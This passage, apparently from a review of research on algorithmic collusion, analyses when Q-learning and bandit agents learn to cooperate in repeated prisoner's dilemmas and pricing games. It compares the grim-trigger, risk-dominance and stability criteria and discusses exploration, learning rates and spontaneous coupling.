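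Evidence from other experiments also favours sizeBAD. Kasberger and colleagues report that *Lab to Algorithms* (Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson, 2024), which studied Q-learning agents with two internal states, also found less cooperation where sizeBAD was larger. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) describes sizeBAD as a selection criterion that controlled experiments with people have validated for the two-player game. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey likewise finds that cooperation falls as sizeBAD rises.

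It's less obvious why sizeBAD should predict cooperation among Q-learners, which have no beliefs about their opponents. It may do so because they face a similar obstacle. An agent that starts to cooperate while its partner is still defecting earns 12 instead of 25, so the value it assigns to cooperating falls. Cooperation can take hold only if both agents try it at about the same time and the benefit is large enough to outweigh the failed attempts.

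### The strategies behind the cooperation rates

An agent with one round of memory can learn only 16 strategies. Kasberger and colleagues read each agent's strategy from its final Q-table. In the hardest games, almost every agent had learned to always defect. With R = 40 and δ = 0.95, only 23 per cent had done so. Another 18 per cent played win-stay, lose-shift, 19 per cent copied the partner's last move as in tit-for-tat, and 13 per cent always cooperated. An agent that always cooperates never punishes defection, so its partner could earn more by defecting in every round.

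With R = 48, the most common strategy in the two most patient games was one the researchers call win-shift, lose-shift, which they had not seen described before. An agent that follows it cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each earns an average of 36.5 per round. This is more than the 25 they would earn by always defecting, but well below the 48 they would earn by always cooperating.

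Win-shift, lose-shift is never an equilibrium, however patient the players are. After a round of mutual defection, the strategy has both agents cooperate. An agent that defects instead earns 50 rather than 48. Both agents then defect in the next round, as they would have done anyway, and the partner cooperates again in the round after that. The defector gains immediately and loses nothing later. Because the strategy responds to a price cut the same way it responds to cooperation, no threat of punishment supports the high prices.

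The agents reach this cycle because of how they update their tables. Early in training, each faces a partner that acts mostly at random. Defecting against such a partner earns 37.5 per round on average, while cooperating earns 30 (with R = 48), so agents tend to learn to defect in every state. As random play becomes rarer, the agents increasingly defect against each other and earn only 25. Kasberger and colleagues explain that an agent's estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection may then fall below its estimate for cooperating, so the agent switches to cooperating. If its partner switches at about the same time, both earn 48 and their estimates of the value of cooperating rise.

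For the cycle to last, each agent must continue to rate cooperation above defection in that state. The two options have these values:

Cooperate: R + δ × (value of defecting after mutual cooperation)

Defect: 50 + δ × (value of defecting after having defected alone)

In a settled cycle, the two values in brackets should be equal, because in both cases a round of mutual defection follows and the cycle resumes. But the agents reach mutual cooperation every other round and almost never defect alone, so their estimate of the second value may date from a period when both were mostly defecting, which would make it too low. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the correct value is about 724, and an underestimate of just over 2 is enough to make defecting look worse than cooperating. With R = 32, the underestimate would have to be about 19. This would help explain why 64 per cent of agents learned the strategy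 at R = 48 but only 2 per cent at R = 32.

The cycle also explains the fall in cooperation at R = 48. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the share of agents using the strategy from 56 to 64 per cent, and two such agents cooperate with each other only half the time. If these agents were generally paired with each other at δ = 0.95, the cycle would account for about 32 of the 60 percentage points of cooperation. More than half of the cooperation in the easiest game would then come from a pattern that either agent could profitably exploit.

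Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with suitable starting values, Q-learning can lead to this strategy or to win-stay, lose-shift. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market also play win-stay, lose-shift.

### Exploration, learning rate and memory

If cooperation depends on outdated estimates, more exploration should change it. Kasberger and colleagues tested this by raising ν to 1,000 and, separately, by keeping the exploration rate at or above 5 per cent throughout training. The table below covers the seven games in which the agents cooperated more than 5 per cent of the time in the main experiment.

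| R | δ | Cooperation at ν = 20 (%) | Cooperation at ν = 1,000 (%) | Cooperation with at least 5% exploration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.90 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 39 | 20 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 55 | 85 | 74 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 31 | 27 | 16 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 66 | 81 | 84 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60 | 91 | 92 |

Raising ν from 20 to 1,000 barely changes average cooperation across all twelve games, from 25 to 26 per cent, because cooperation becomes much more common in the three easiest games and less common in the others. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, the grim-trigger constraint holds comfortably, yet most of the cooperation disappears when the agents explore more.

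The strategies also change. In the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift becomes the most common strategy once ν reaches 100, while win-shift, lose-shift eventually declines. The minimum discount factor for win-stay, lose-shift is higher than for grim trigger. It is 0.09 for R = 48 and 0.67 for R = 40, and no discount factor is high enough for R = 32.

This helps explain a result that Kasberger and colleagues find puzzling. With R = 32, δ = 0.95 and ν = 1,000, 92 per cent of agents always defect. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium in that game, although the researchers describe it as one. An agent that defects earns 50 and then 25 before cooperation resumes, a discounted total of 73.75, compared with 62.4 from cooperating in both rounds. Agents that have explored enough to discover this should abandon win-stay, lose-shift.

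Even the stricter threshold is not sufficient for cooperation. The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 meets it, but cooperation was zero at ν = 1,000.

The learning rate matters mainly when it is very low. In the same four games, about 70 per cent of agents always defected at α = 0.05, compared with about 20 per cent at each higher rate tested, up to 0.25. With R = 40 and δ = 0.9, lowering α from 0.15 to 0.05 reduced cooperation from about 40 to 16 per cent. Averaged over all games and levels of exploration, however, moving from the lowest α to the highest raises cooperation by only about 2 percentage points among agents with one round of memory, and lowers it by about 2 points when the regression includes agents with longer memories.

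Extending an agent's memory from one round to two enlarges its table from 8 entries to 32, and a third round enlarges it to 128. The researchers adjusted the exploration schedule to keep ν constant. With ν = 20, cooperation in the easiest game (R = 48, δ = 0.95) fell from 60 per cent with one round of memory to 49 per cent with two and 46 per cent with three. One reason is that longer memory allows longer cycles. With two rounds of memory, 41 per cent of agents learned a rule of cooperating only after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection. Two agents following that rule cooperate in one round out of three.

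With ν = 1,000, longer memory had the opposite effect in the easiest game, raising cooperation from 91 per cent to almost 100 per cent. When R = 48 and the agents were less patient (δ = 0.75), it reduced cooperation from 27 per cent to 3 per cent with two rounds of memory and to zero with three. Agents with more memory and more exploration therefore collude more in the easiest games, but they need more favourable conditions to collude at all.

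### Why grim trigger appears when partners change

Grim trigger almost never appeared among pairs that trained together without interruption. Its estimated share never exceeded 0.1 per cent for agents with one, two or three rounds of memory. This is partly because of how Kasberger and colleagues classify strategies. They count an agent that cooperates only after mutual cooperation as a grim-trigger player if the pair was still cooperating when training ended. If the pair was defecting by then, they count the agent as always defecting, because it will never cooperate again.

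Random exploration makes the second outcome very likely, because after one accidental defection, two grim-trigger agents can return to cooperation only if both cooperate at random in the same round. Two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so they have many more opportunities to learn that cooperation is worthwhile.

When ten agents play games of random length and switch partners after each one, win-shift, lose-shift disappears and grim trigger becomes the main cooperative strategy. Each agent has a separate entry for the start of a game, so a grim-trigger player that has been defecting can cooperate again when a new game starts. Restarts alone don't explain the change, because agents that restarted repeatedly with the same partner still cooperated mainly through win-stay, lose-shift and win-shift, lose-shift.

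Changing partners probably matters because an agent then meets many opponents that defect. Against an opponent that always defects, both of those strategies cooperate in every other round and earn 18.5 on average. A grim-trigger player loses 13 once and defects from then on. Kasberger and colleagues caution that groups of ten also trained for longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

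Even so, cooperation in these groups exceeded 10 per cent only with δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48, the two games with the smallest sizeBAD in the design. The arrangement that produced grim trigger also produced the least cooperation. In the games with the highest cooperation rates, the agents mostly used other strategies.

### People in the same games and people facing algorithms

People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve games of the main experiment, and significantly more in eight. Their average cooperation rate was 54 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the agents. But the ranking of the games was similar for both, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of rates in the first table. Schaefer also finds correlations above 0.8 between people and Q-learners under similar conditions. The agents cooperated more than people only when they explored much more, and then only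 in the easiest games.

People also start out differently from Q-learners. In the four games that Kasberger and colleagues ran themselves, participants cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in their first repeated game and between 86 and 99 per cent in their last. Between 83 and 95 per cent of them used versions of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The constraint therefore describes people's threats in these games better than those of co-trained Q-learners.

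In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,847 people online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.375 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.583. Some played other people, some played a program that imitated earlier participants, and others played a program that had learned to maximise its own payoff. The researchers told each participant which kind of opponent they faced.

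The learning program used a variant of Q-learning and trained against the imitator rather than another learner. The imitator's behaviour came from a fixed set of human data. The table shows how often each side cooperated in the opening round.

| δ | sizeBAD | People facing people (%) | People facing the imitator (%) | People facing the learner (%) | The learner itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
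| 0.40 | 0.92 | 41 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53 | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77 | 65 | 57 | 100 |

All three discount factors satisfy the grim-trigger constraint, but the learner opened with cooperation only at the one that also satisfies the risk-dominance criterion. Blonski and colleagues present this as complete agreement with that criterion. But the result covers only three discount factors and one set of payoffs, so any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well.

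The human data that the learner trained on may also explain the result. At δ = 0.55, opening with cooperation is the better choice only if at least 56 per cent of opponents will cooperate conditionally, and 53 per cent of people opened with cooperation. At δ = 0.85, the required share is 14 per cent, and 77 per cent of people opened with cooperation. A program that found the best response to this population would therefore behave as the learner did. In a more cooperative population, the same program might cooperate below the risk-dominance threshold.

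People cooperated less with the learner than with each other even at δ = 0.85, where it always opened with cooperation. They earned an average of 87 points per round while the learner earned 56, so its cooperation left it open to exploitation. By contrast, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) finds that people cooperate with an AI agent at high rates, but they follow conditional rules and don't develop the trust they show towards other people.

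When two of these payoff-maximising learners met in simulations, the risk-dominance criterion predicted their behaviour almost perfectly. At δ = 0.85 they could cooperate even though they had not trained against each other, unlike most of the re-paired pricing agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Each pricing agent had adapted to a single partner, whereas these learners had learned from the same varied human population. Training programs separately may therefore do less to prevent collusion when they have learned from similar opponents.

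## How learning and exploration rates move the boundary

Kasberger and colleagues studied a game that comfortably satisfies the grim-trigger constraint. When they made their agents explore more, without changing the payoffs or the discount factor, most of the cooperation disappeared. A boundary that predicts what Q-learners do must therefore depend on how they learn as well as on the game. Schaefer looked for such a boundary by simulating pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory and constant learning and exploration rates.

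### The pull towards cooperation and the pull towards defection

Schaefer starts from the population model described earlier. If p is the share of grim-trigger players, and A and B are the gain and loss that define sizeBAD, then p changes at the rate

p(1 − p)[pA − (1 − p)B]

A potential function describes the hill and valleys of that model. Its height at p is

U(p) = −∫₀ᵖ x(1 − x)[xA − (1 − x)B] dx

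Inside the grim-trigger region, the valleys are at p = 0 and p = 1, and the hilltop is at sizeBAD. Schaefer measures the pull towards cooperation by the drop from the hilltop to p = 1, and the pull towards defection by the drop to p = 0. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, A is 35 and B is 13, which puts the hilltop at 0.27. The drop towards cooperation is then 1.97, about 14 times the drop of 0.14 towards defection.

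Although Schaefer treats the depths of the valleys as extra information, solving the integral shows that the ratio depends on sizeBAD alone. Writing b for sizeBAD, it equals

(1 − b)³(1 + b) / [b³(2 − b)]

What Schaefer adds to sizeBAD is a statement of how large the ratio has to be. Cooperative strategies start to appear when

(pull towards cooperation) / (pull towards defection) = [δ/(1 − δ)] · K(α) · ε

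The factor δ/(1 − δ) is 1 at δ = 0.5, 3 at δ = 0.75 and 19 at δ = 0.95, so more patient agents need a larger ratio. Patience still favours cooperation overall, because it raises the agents' actual ratio much faster than the ratio they need. With R = 40, the actual ratio grows from 14 at δ = 0.75 to about 5,000 at δ = 0.95.

The required ratio is proportional to the exploration rate ε, plausibly because a partner's frequent random defections make cooperation less rewarding, since a cooperator earns S more often and mutual cooperation breaks down more often.

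K(α) adjusts for the learning rate, α. Schaefer's estimates of K(α) rise from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.10, so fast learners need a much stronger pull than slow ones, possibly because a high learning rate gives more weight to each unlucky round.

Schaefer mostly uses the logarithm of the ratio minus the logarithm of δ/(1 − δ). For R = 40 and δ = 0.75, this log-ratio is about 1.6, so K(α)·ε must be below 4.8 for cooperation to emerge. Learning rates (α) up to 0.06 meet this condition at an exploration rate of 1 per cent, but only α = 0.01 does at 10 per cent.

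The next table applies the frontier to five games from the previous section, with α = 0.05. The third column gives r + δ − 1, the distance inside the grim-trigger region as a share of its maximum.

| R | δ | Share of maximum distance | Ratio of pulls | Ratio needed at ε = 0.01 | at ε = 0.05 | at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 14 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 29 | 30 | 150 | 300 |
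| 48 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 87 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 402 | 63 | 317 | 633 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 510 | 30 | 150 | 300 |

Cooperation is a risk-dominant equilibrium in all five games. The frontier predicts cooperation in four of them when agents explore 1 per cent of the time, in three at 5 per cent and in one at 10 per cent.

### How well the frontier fits

Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, running 100 games of a million rounds for each. The learning rate α and the exploration rate ε both ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. The agents started with optimistic tables, in which every entry equalled the value of permanent mutual cooperation.

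The share of cooperative strategies rises steeply as the log-ratio passes the critical value only in games where r + δ exceeds 1.5, which are more than half the maximum distance inside the grim-trigger region. The rise is more gradual closer to the grim-trigger constraint, as in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Very close to the constraint, some slow learners cooperate almost always even though the frontier predicts defection. Schaefer could not attribute this cooperation to any of the strategies that dominate elsewhere.

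Starting the agents with pessimistic tables lowered cooperation everywhere but did not move the boundary, and games of five million rounds gave similar results.

K(α) has no theoretical derivation. Schaefer fitted each value to the simulated data by minimising the error, using only games in the sharp zone, and describes the whole approach as exploratory. Even in that zone, the mean squared error in the log-ratio is between 1.3 and 1.8, so the frontier is typically off by a factor of three or four in the ratio of pulls. That error is tolerable when the ratio varies from below one to many thousands, but it makes predictions for games near the frontier unreliable. For learners without memory, however, *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives an exact relation between the learning rate and the payoffs that separates cooperation from defection.

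The frontier does well on simulations that Schaefer did not use to fit it. In the simulations where Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5 per cent or more, the learning rate was 0.15, a little above Schaefer's range. With K at its value for α = 0.10, the frontier predicts cooperation in three of the seven games reported above: R = 40 with δ = 0.95, and R = 48 with δ = 0.9 or 0.95. The agents cooperated between 74 and 92 per cent of the time in those three games and at most 16 per cent in the other four. A cut-off anywhere between 0.06 and 0.09 on sizeBAD would sort the games equally well, but sizeBAD gives no reason to put it there instead of at 0.5.

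In Schaefer's simulations, slow learners cooperate more readily, whereas Kasberger and colleagues found less cooperation at a learning rate of α = 0.05 than at higher rates. Their agents explored only briefly in those runs, which may have left slow learners too little experience to move away from defection.

Schaefer's definition of cooperation also limits what we can infer about threats from the frontier. It counts a pair as cooperative if their learned strategies lead them out of mutual defection and neither player ends up exploited more than half the time. Two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift qualify, as do two that always cooperate and two that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Two grim-trigger players do not qualify, because they never recover from a defection. Schaefer found no comparably clear frontier when the definition included unforgiving strategies.

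The frontier therefore uses grim trigger's payoffs to predict when agents will learn a different strategy. Deep inside the region, always cooperating tends to displace win-stay, lose-shift as the log-ratio rises. A firm whose rival always charges the high price faces no threat of punishment, so agents don't necessarily learn to punish under the conditions most favourable to high prices.

### Agents that take turns to learn

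The grim-trigger constraint becomes exact if only one agent learns at a time. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) have the players take turns learning, each finding its best strategy while the other's stays fixed. They look for strategies that are the best reply to themselves, because two players using such a strategy would have no reason to change. For each of the 16 strategies with one round of memory, they calculate the table entries that a player would learn against it and check whether choosing the higher entry in every row reproduces that strategy.

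When both agents play grim trigger with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 160 and defecting is worth 125. After any other outcome, defecting is worth 100 and cooperating 87. In each case grim trigger chooses the action with the higher value, so it is the best reply to itself. Usui and Ueda show that this holds exactly when δ > (T − R)/(T − P). Win-stay, lose-shift is also the best reply to itself when δ > (T − R)/(R − P), and always defecting is at every δ.

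No other strategy passes except for special combinations of payoffs and δ. Tit-for-tat fails because two players using it would take turns exploiting each other after a single defection, and either could do better by cooperating to end the cycle. Schaefer notes that Q-learning follows these best replies when agents take turns learning and average over an infinite batch of rounds before each update.

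Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that, when agents learn together, a pair of strategies is stable under the average movement of Q-learning if each agent's prescribed action is strictly the best reply in every state. Agents whose estimates are already close to such a pair will, on average, move closer. This doesn't show that agents starting elsewhere will reach that pair, and always defecting is stable too.

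Exploration changes which strategies are best replies, because each agent must allow for its partner's random moves. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, derive thresholds for a close relative of Q-learning that takes its own future exploration into account when it values a state. With R = 40, their formulas give these minimum discount factors:

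| Exploration rate | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 | none below 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift is the more sensitive of the two.

Grim trigger can also have a maximum discount factor. Suppose two grim-trigger players are punishing each other. A player that cooperates anyway loses P − S in most rounds, but its partner will eventually cooperate at random, which restarts mutual cooperation. For a very patient player, the later gain may outweigh these losses, so that punishing is no longer its best choice. With payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2 and an exploration rate of 1 per cent, grim trigger is a best reply to itself only for δ between about 0.34 and 0.986. Geng and colleagues also find that grim trigger becomes unstable at high δ and low ε.

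When exploration is rare, the formula implies that this upper limit exists only if P − S is less than half of R − P. None of the twelve games in Kasberger and colleagues' study meets that condition, so the limit cannot explain why grim trigger was so rare in them.

### Why learning at the same time breaks the link with best replies

To find a best reply, an agent needs up-to-date values for every action against its opponent's current strategy. Two Q-learners training together never have them, because each updates only one value per round while its partner keeps changing. An action can therefore look good or bad because of what both agents happened to be doing when its value was last updated.

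Bertrand and colleagues prove that this can lead from defection to cooperation. In their proof, both players act on one shared table, which initially has them defect in every state, and they start from mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift must be an equilibrium, which requires δ > (T − R)/(R − P) and a small enough ε. The initial values must also be optimistic, within limits. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 100 and 125.7, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation between 125.7 and 160.

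Without exploration, learning then has three stages:

- Both players keep defecting, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 100, which is what 25 per round is worth. Once it drops below the value of cooperating, both players switch to cooperating in that state.
- They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the win-shift, lose-shift cycle. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 125.7.
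- When it drops below the value of cooperating in that state, both players continue cooperating. They have learned win-stay, lose-shift, and their choices no longer change.

The agents depart from best replies most clearly in the second stage. The 125.7 figure is the value of defecting when the partner defects in the same round. A player considering a price cut on its own against win-stay, lose-shift should instead compare 160, the value of cooperating, with 158.75, the value of earning 50, then 25, and then 40 forever. Cooperating is still better, but only by 1.25. The agents never make this comparison, because neither has cut its price alone.

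Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that explore reach either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift with high probability if α and ε are small enough, in time proportional to 1/α. In their simulations with δ = 0.6, lowering both rates made cooperation more likely, and the agents did not cooperate in any run at ε = 0.2. The proof depends on the shared table because it makes both players switch at the same moment, which agents with separate tables may not do.

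Barfuss and Meylahn give each agent its own table and measure the effect of incomplete learning. If both agents switched straight to their best replies, at most 4 of the 256 pairs of strategies would lead to win-stay, lose-shift. When each update instead moves the agents only part of the way towards the correct values, 40 to 50 per cent of random starting tables lead there, provided the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε are below about 0.1. These agents still have perfect information about each other's current strategy, so the increase comes entirely from the gradual updates.

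Noise raises cooperation further. Barfuss and Meylahn also simulated agents that learn from batches of a few thousand rounds, so chance affects their estimates. With δ = 0.99, the share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80 per cent. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that chance can move a pair out of any of the three equilibria, but less easily out of win-stay, lose-shift, so pairs accumulate there over time.

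Random errors in the estimates differ from random actions, although exploration contributes to both. In the same simulations, an exploration rate of 0.3 produced little cooperation, while a very low rate slowed learning. Geng and colleagues find that estimation errors shrink with the square root of the batch size, and that smaller batches help agents escape defection sooner.

### A boundary based on stability

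If noise can always dislodge agents from a pair of strategies, it makes more sense to ask how much time they spend cooperating than which strategy they finally learn. Meylahn and Schäfer (also spelled Schaefer) take this approach with constant exploration in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026). They prove that at low enough learning rates, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. Mutual defection is one such pair, so neither cooperation nor defection is permanent.

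To predict which dominates, they compare how easily noise can break each equilibrium. An agent abandons a strategy when errors reverse the order of two entries in its table, which is most likely where the gap between them is smallest. Without exploration, the smallest gap under always defect is P − S, the cost of cooperating alone. Under win-stay, lose-shift it is δ(R − P) − (T − R), the net loss from cutting the price once. Cooperation should dominate when the second quantity exceeds the first, hence

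δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P)

The numerator is the same as in the risk-dominance threshold, so the minimum δ here also depends on S. With R = 48 the minimum is 0.65. Under the full formula, it rises to 0.74 at an exploration rate of 5 per cent and 0.84 at 10 per cent. With R = 40 no discount factor is high enough. At δ = 0.75, for example, the gap protecting cooperation is 1.25 and the gap protecting defection is 13.

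Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of parameters, running each combination ten times for 200 million rounds. The rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of classification accuracy where a perfect score is 1 and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. They derived the rule without fitting it to the simulations, but the derivation is heuristic and assumes that noise is about equally strong in both equilibria.

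Unlike Schaefer's frontier, the rule does not depend on the learning rate α. This may be partly because Schaefer examined strategies after a fixed number of rounds, while Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time spent in each strategy once the starting values no longer mattered. In their account, α affects how long the starting values matter.

The rule does less well on the seven games of Kasberger and colleagues with at least 5 per cent exploration, where it gets two wrong. It predicts defection with R = 40 and δ = 0.95, where the agents cooperated 74 per cent of the time, and narrowly predicts cooperation with R = 48 and δ = 0.75, where they cooperated 16 per cent of the time. Meylahn and Schäfer found that grim trigger was practically absent at the discount factors they tested, which went no higher than 0.85 because play above that often failed to settle into stable proportions even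 after 200 million rounds.

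## Cooperation among learners that cannot punish

Most of the agents described so far remembered at least one round, so they could have learned to punish, which agents with no memory cannot do. Once the strategies of memoryless agents are fixed, defecting earns more in every round without lowering later payoffs, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however high δ is. Simulated agents without memory nevertheless often cooperate, even when δ is zero, where the grim-trigger condition fails in every prisoner's dilemma.

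### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study a game in which two players each have two dollars. Each player either keeps the money or invests it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Investing is cooperating, so R = 2g, T = 2 + g, P = 2 and S = g. Keeping the money earns a player 2 − g more than investing it, whatever the other player does. The grim-trigger threshold is (2 − g)/g, which falls as g rises.

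Banchio and Mantegazza simulated Q-learners without memory in this game for 100,000 rounds, with α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Mutual defection prevailed only at low values of g. At higher values the agents cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of mutual defection.

The cause is that each agent updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Take g = 1.8, so that T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36. Suppose both agents have been cooperating, and a few random defections have pushed Alice's estimate for defecting just above 36. With no further experiments, the update rule gives the following estimates:

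| | Alice's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Bob's estimates (cooperate, defect) | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36.00, 36.01 | 36.00, 35.95 | Alice defects, Bob cooperates |
| After one round | 36.00, 36.02 | 35.91, 35.95 | Both defect |
| After two rounds | 36.00, 35.94 | 35.91, 35.87 | Both cooperate |

Bob earns only 1.8 in the first round, so his estimate for cooperating drops below his estimate for defecting. Both agents then defect and earn 2 each, which lowers both agents' estimates for defecting. Alice's estimate for cooperating is still 36, because she has not cooperated since Bob began to defect. She therefore never learns how little she would earn by cooperating with a defector, and both agents return to cooperation together. Occasional experiments with defection then raise the estimates for defecting again, and the cycle repeats.

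Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. It resembles punishment from outside because one firm cuts its price, its rival follows, and both prices recover. But Bob reacted only to his own low payoff, without observing what Alice did. Banchio and Mantegazza count the result as collusion because an observer could not distinguish it from a market in which firms punish suspected price cuts. It would not qualify under the narrower definition that Calvano and colleagues use.

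### How much exploration breaks the coupling

More exploration weakens the coupling because agents then try defection more often while their partner is cooperating, and cooperation more often while their partner is defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cooperative cycle can last only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

We can rearrange this as

(1 − ε)² > (2 − g)/g

The right-hand side is the grim-trigger threshold, and the left-hand side is the probability that neither agent experiments in a given round. In this family of games, the condition for coupling is therefore the grim-trigger constraint with (1 − ε)² in place of the discount factor δ, and δ has no effect.

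The table applies their formulas to four values of g. The last column gives the predicted share of time that both agents prefer cooperation once they are in the cooperative cycle.

| g | Grim-trigger threshold for δ | Highest ε that allows coupling | Time cooperating at ε = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 95 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 98 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 99 |

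This pattern fits the grim-trigger constraint only because of the values chosen for δ and ε, so it doesn't support the constraint. At δ = 0.9 the constraint holds from about g = 1.05, and at ε = 0.1 coupling becomes possible from about g = 1.10, so the two boundaries almost coincide. At δ = 0.3 the constraint would require g to be at least 1.54, while the predicted boundary for coupling would stay at 1.10.

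The proof replaces the agents' random updates with their average, which is accurate only when the learning rate is very small. It also assumes that both agents start with the same estimates. Some starting estimates lead to defection even below the critical ε. When the agents' starting estimates differ, play becomes chaotic, but Banchio and Mantegazza find that on average it stays close to a similar cooperative pattern.

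They also give a sufficient condition for the coupling to disappear. If an agent learns about all its actions at the same speed, and its opponents keep trying all of theirs, it will learn to play any action that is best whatever the others do, which in the prisoner's dilemma is defection. At ε = 0.1 the speeds are unequal, because an agent that prefers cooperation updates its estimate for cooperating in 95 per cent of rounds and its estimate for defecting in only 5 per cent. One way to equalise them is to work out what each unchosen action would have earned and update every estimate after every round.

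### Updating the prices an agent did not charge

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compare the two kinds of updating in a market where firms sell identical products. Each unit costs 2 to produce, buyers will pay up to 10, and firms choose from 100 prices. The highest static Nash price of these is 2.13. In the main experiment the agents have no memory and, with δ = 0, care only about current profit. Two such firms would need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain any price above cost with grim trigger.

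When two agents updated the estimated value of only the price they had just charged, all 1,000 runs ended above the static Nash price. The median final price was 8.39, about 80 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When the agents updated the estimates for every price, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price, no run ended above 2.13, and prices settled after about 115 rounds instead of 4,550.

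High prices survive here because the agents stop learning about the alternatives. Each agent's profit estimates start above anything it could earn, so it tries many prices and lowers its estimate for each. A price that the rival undercuts earns nothing, and the estimate for it keeps falling until the agent stops choosing that price. Eventually both agents happen to choose the same price, and each earns more from half the market than its estimate for any other price. At 8.39, each firm earns about 3.2. Undercutting slightly would earn nearly twice as much, but each agent's estimates for lower prices are out of date, and it never tries those prices again.

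The two-price version that Banchio and Mantegazza analyse shows that collusion does not require the grim-trigger condition to hold. The payoffs are T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0.625 and S = 0, which give a threshold of 0.4, the same as in the two-price game at the start. At δ = 0, two agents that value the high price at 1 and the low price at less than 1 will keep charging the high price. They undervalue the low price, which would earn 1.25. Banchio and Mantegazza report that collusion in this game also survives some random exploration.

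Asker and colleagues made the agents experiment at random for twice as long as they had originally needed to settle, then turned the experiments off. This had only limited success in lowering prices. Telling the agents that demand falls as price rises was far more effective, even though they still saw neither the demand formula nor the rival's price. An agent can then rule out some of its estimates for prices it did not charge.

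Adding competitors also lowered prices when agents updated only the price they had charged. The share of runs ending above the Nash price fell from 100 per cent with two firms to 72 per cent with three, 20 per cent with four and 0.1 per cent with ten. The grim-trigger threshold can't explain this decline. It also rises with the number of firms, but δ = 0 is below it in every case. A more likely explanation is that a high price survives only if no firm undercuts it, and the chance that at least one firm will do so grows with the number of firms.

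Asker and colleagues argue that real pricing software lies between the two extremes, since a shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price can guess how much would have sold at another. When agents valued the future and remembered past prices, prices exceeded the static Nash level under both methods, though they were lower when the agents updated every price. Asker and colleagues compare these agents with agents that had no memory and conclude that much of the increase above the Nash price had nothing to do with punishment.

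### Sellers that experiment at the same time

Agents can also reach high prices because their experiments coincide. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study bandit algorithms, which look for the best of several options by sometimes trying others and otherwise using the one that has done best so far. Their two sellers use a version called UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus for rarely charged prices, and charges the price with the highest score. Each seller ignores its rival's price and treats the rival's effect on its profit as random noise.

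Each seller in the main simulations has no costs and sells 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price) units. The static Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 units of sales if it does so alone, but only 0.03 units if its rival raises its price by 0.10 too. If the two always experiment together, each will therefore underestimate the sales it would lose by raising its price alone.

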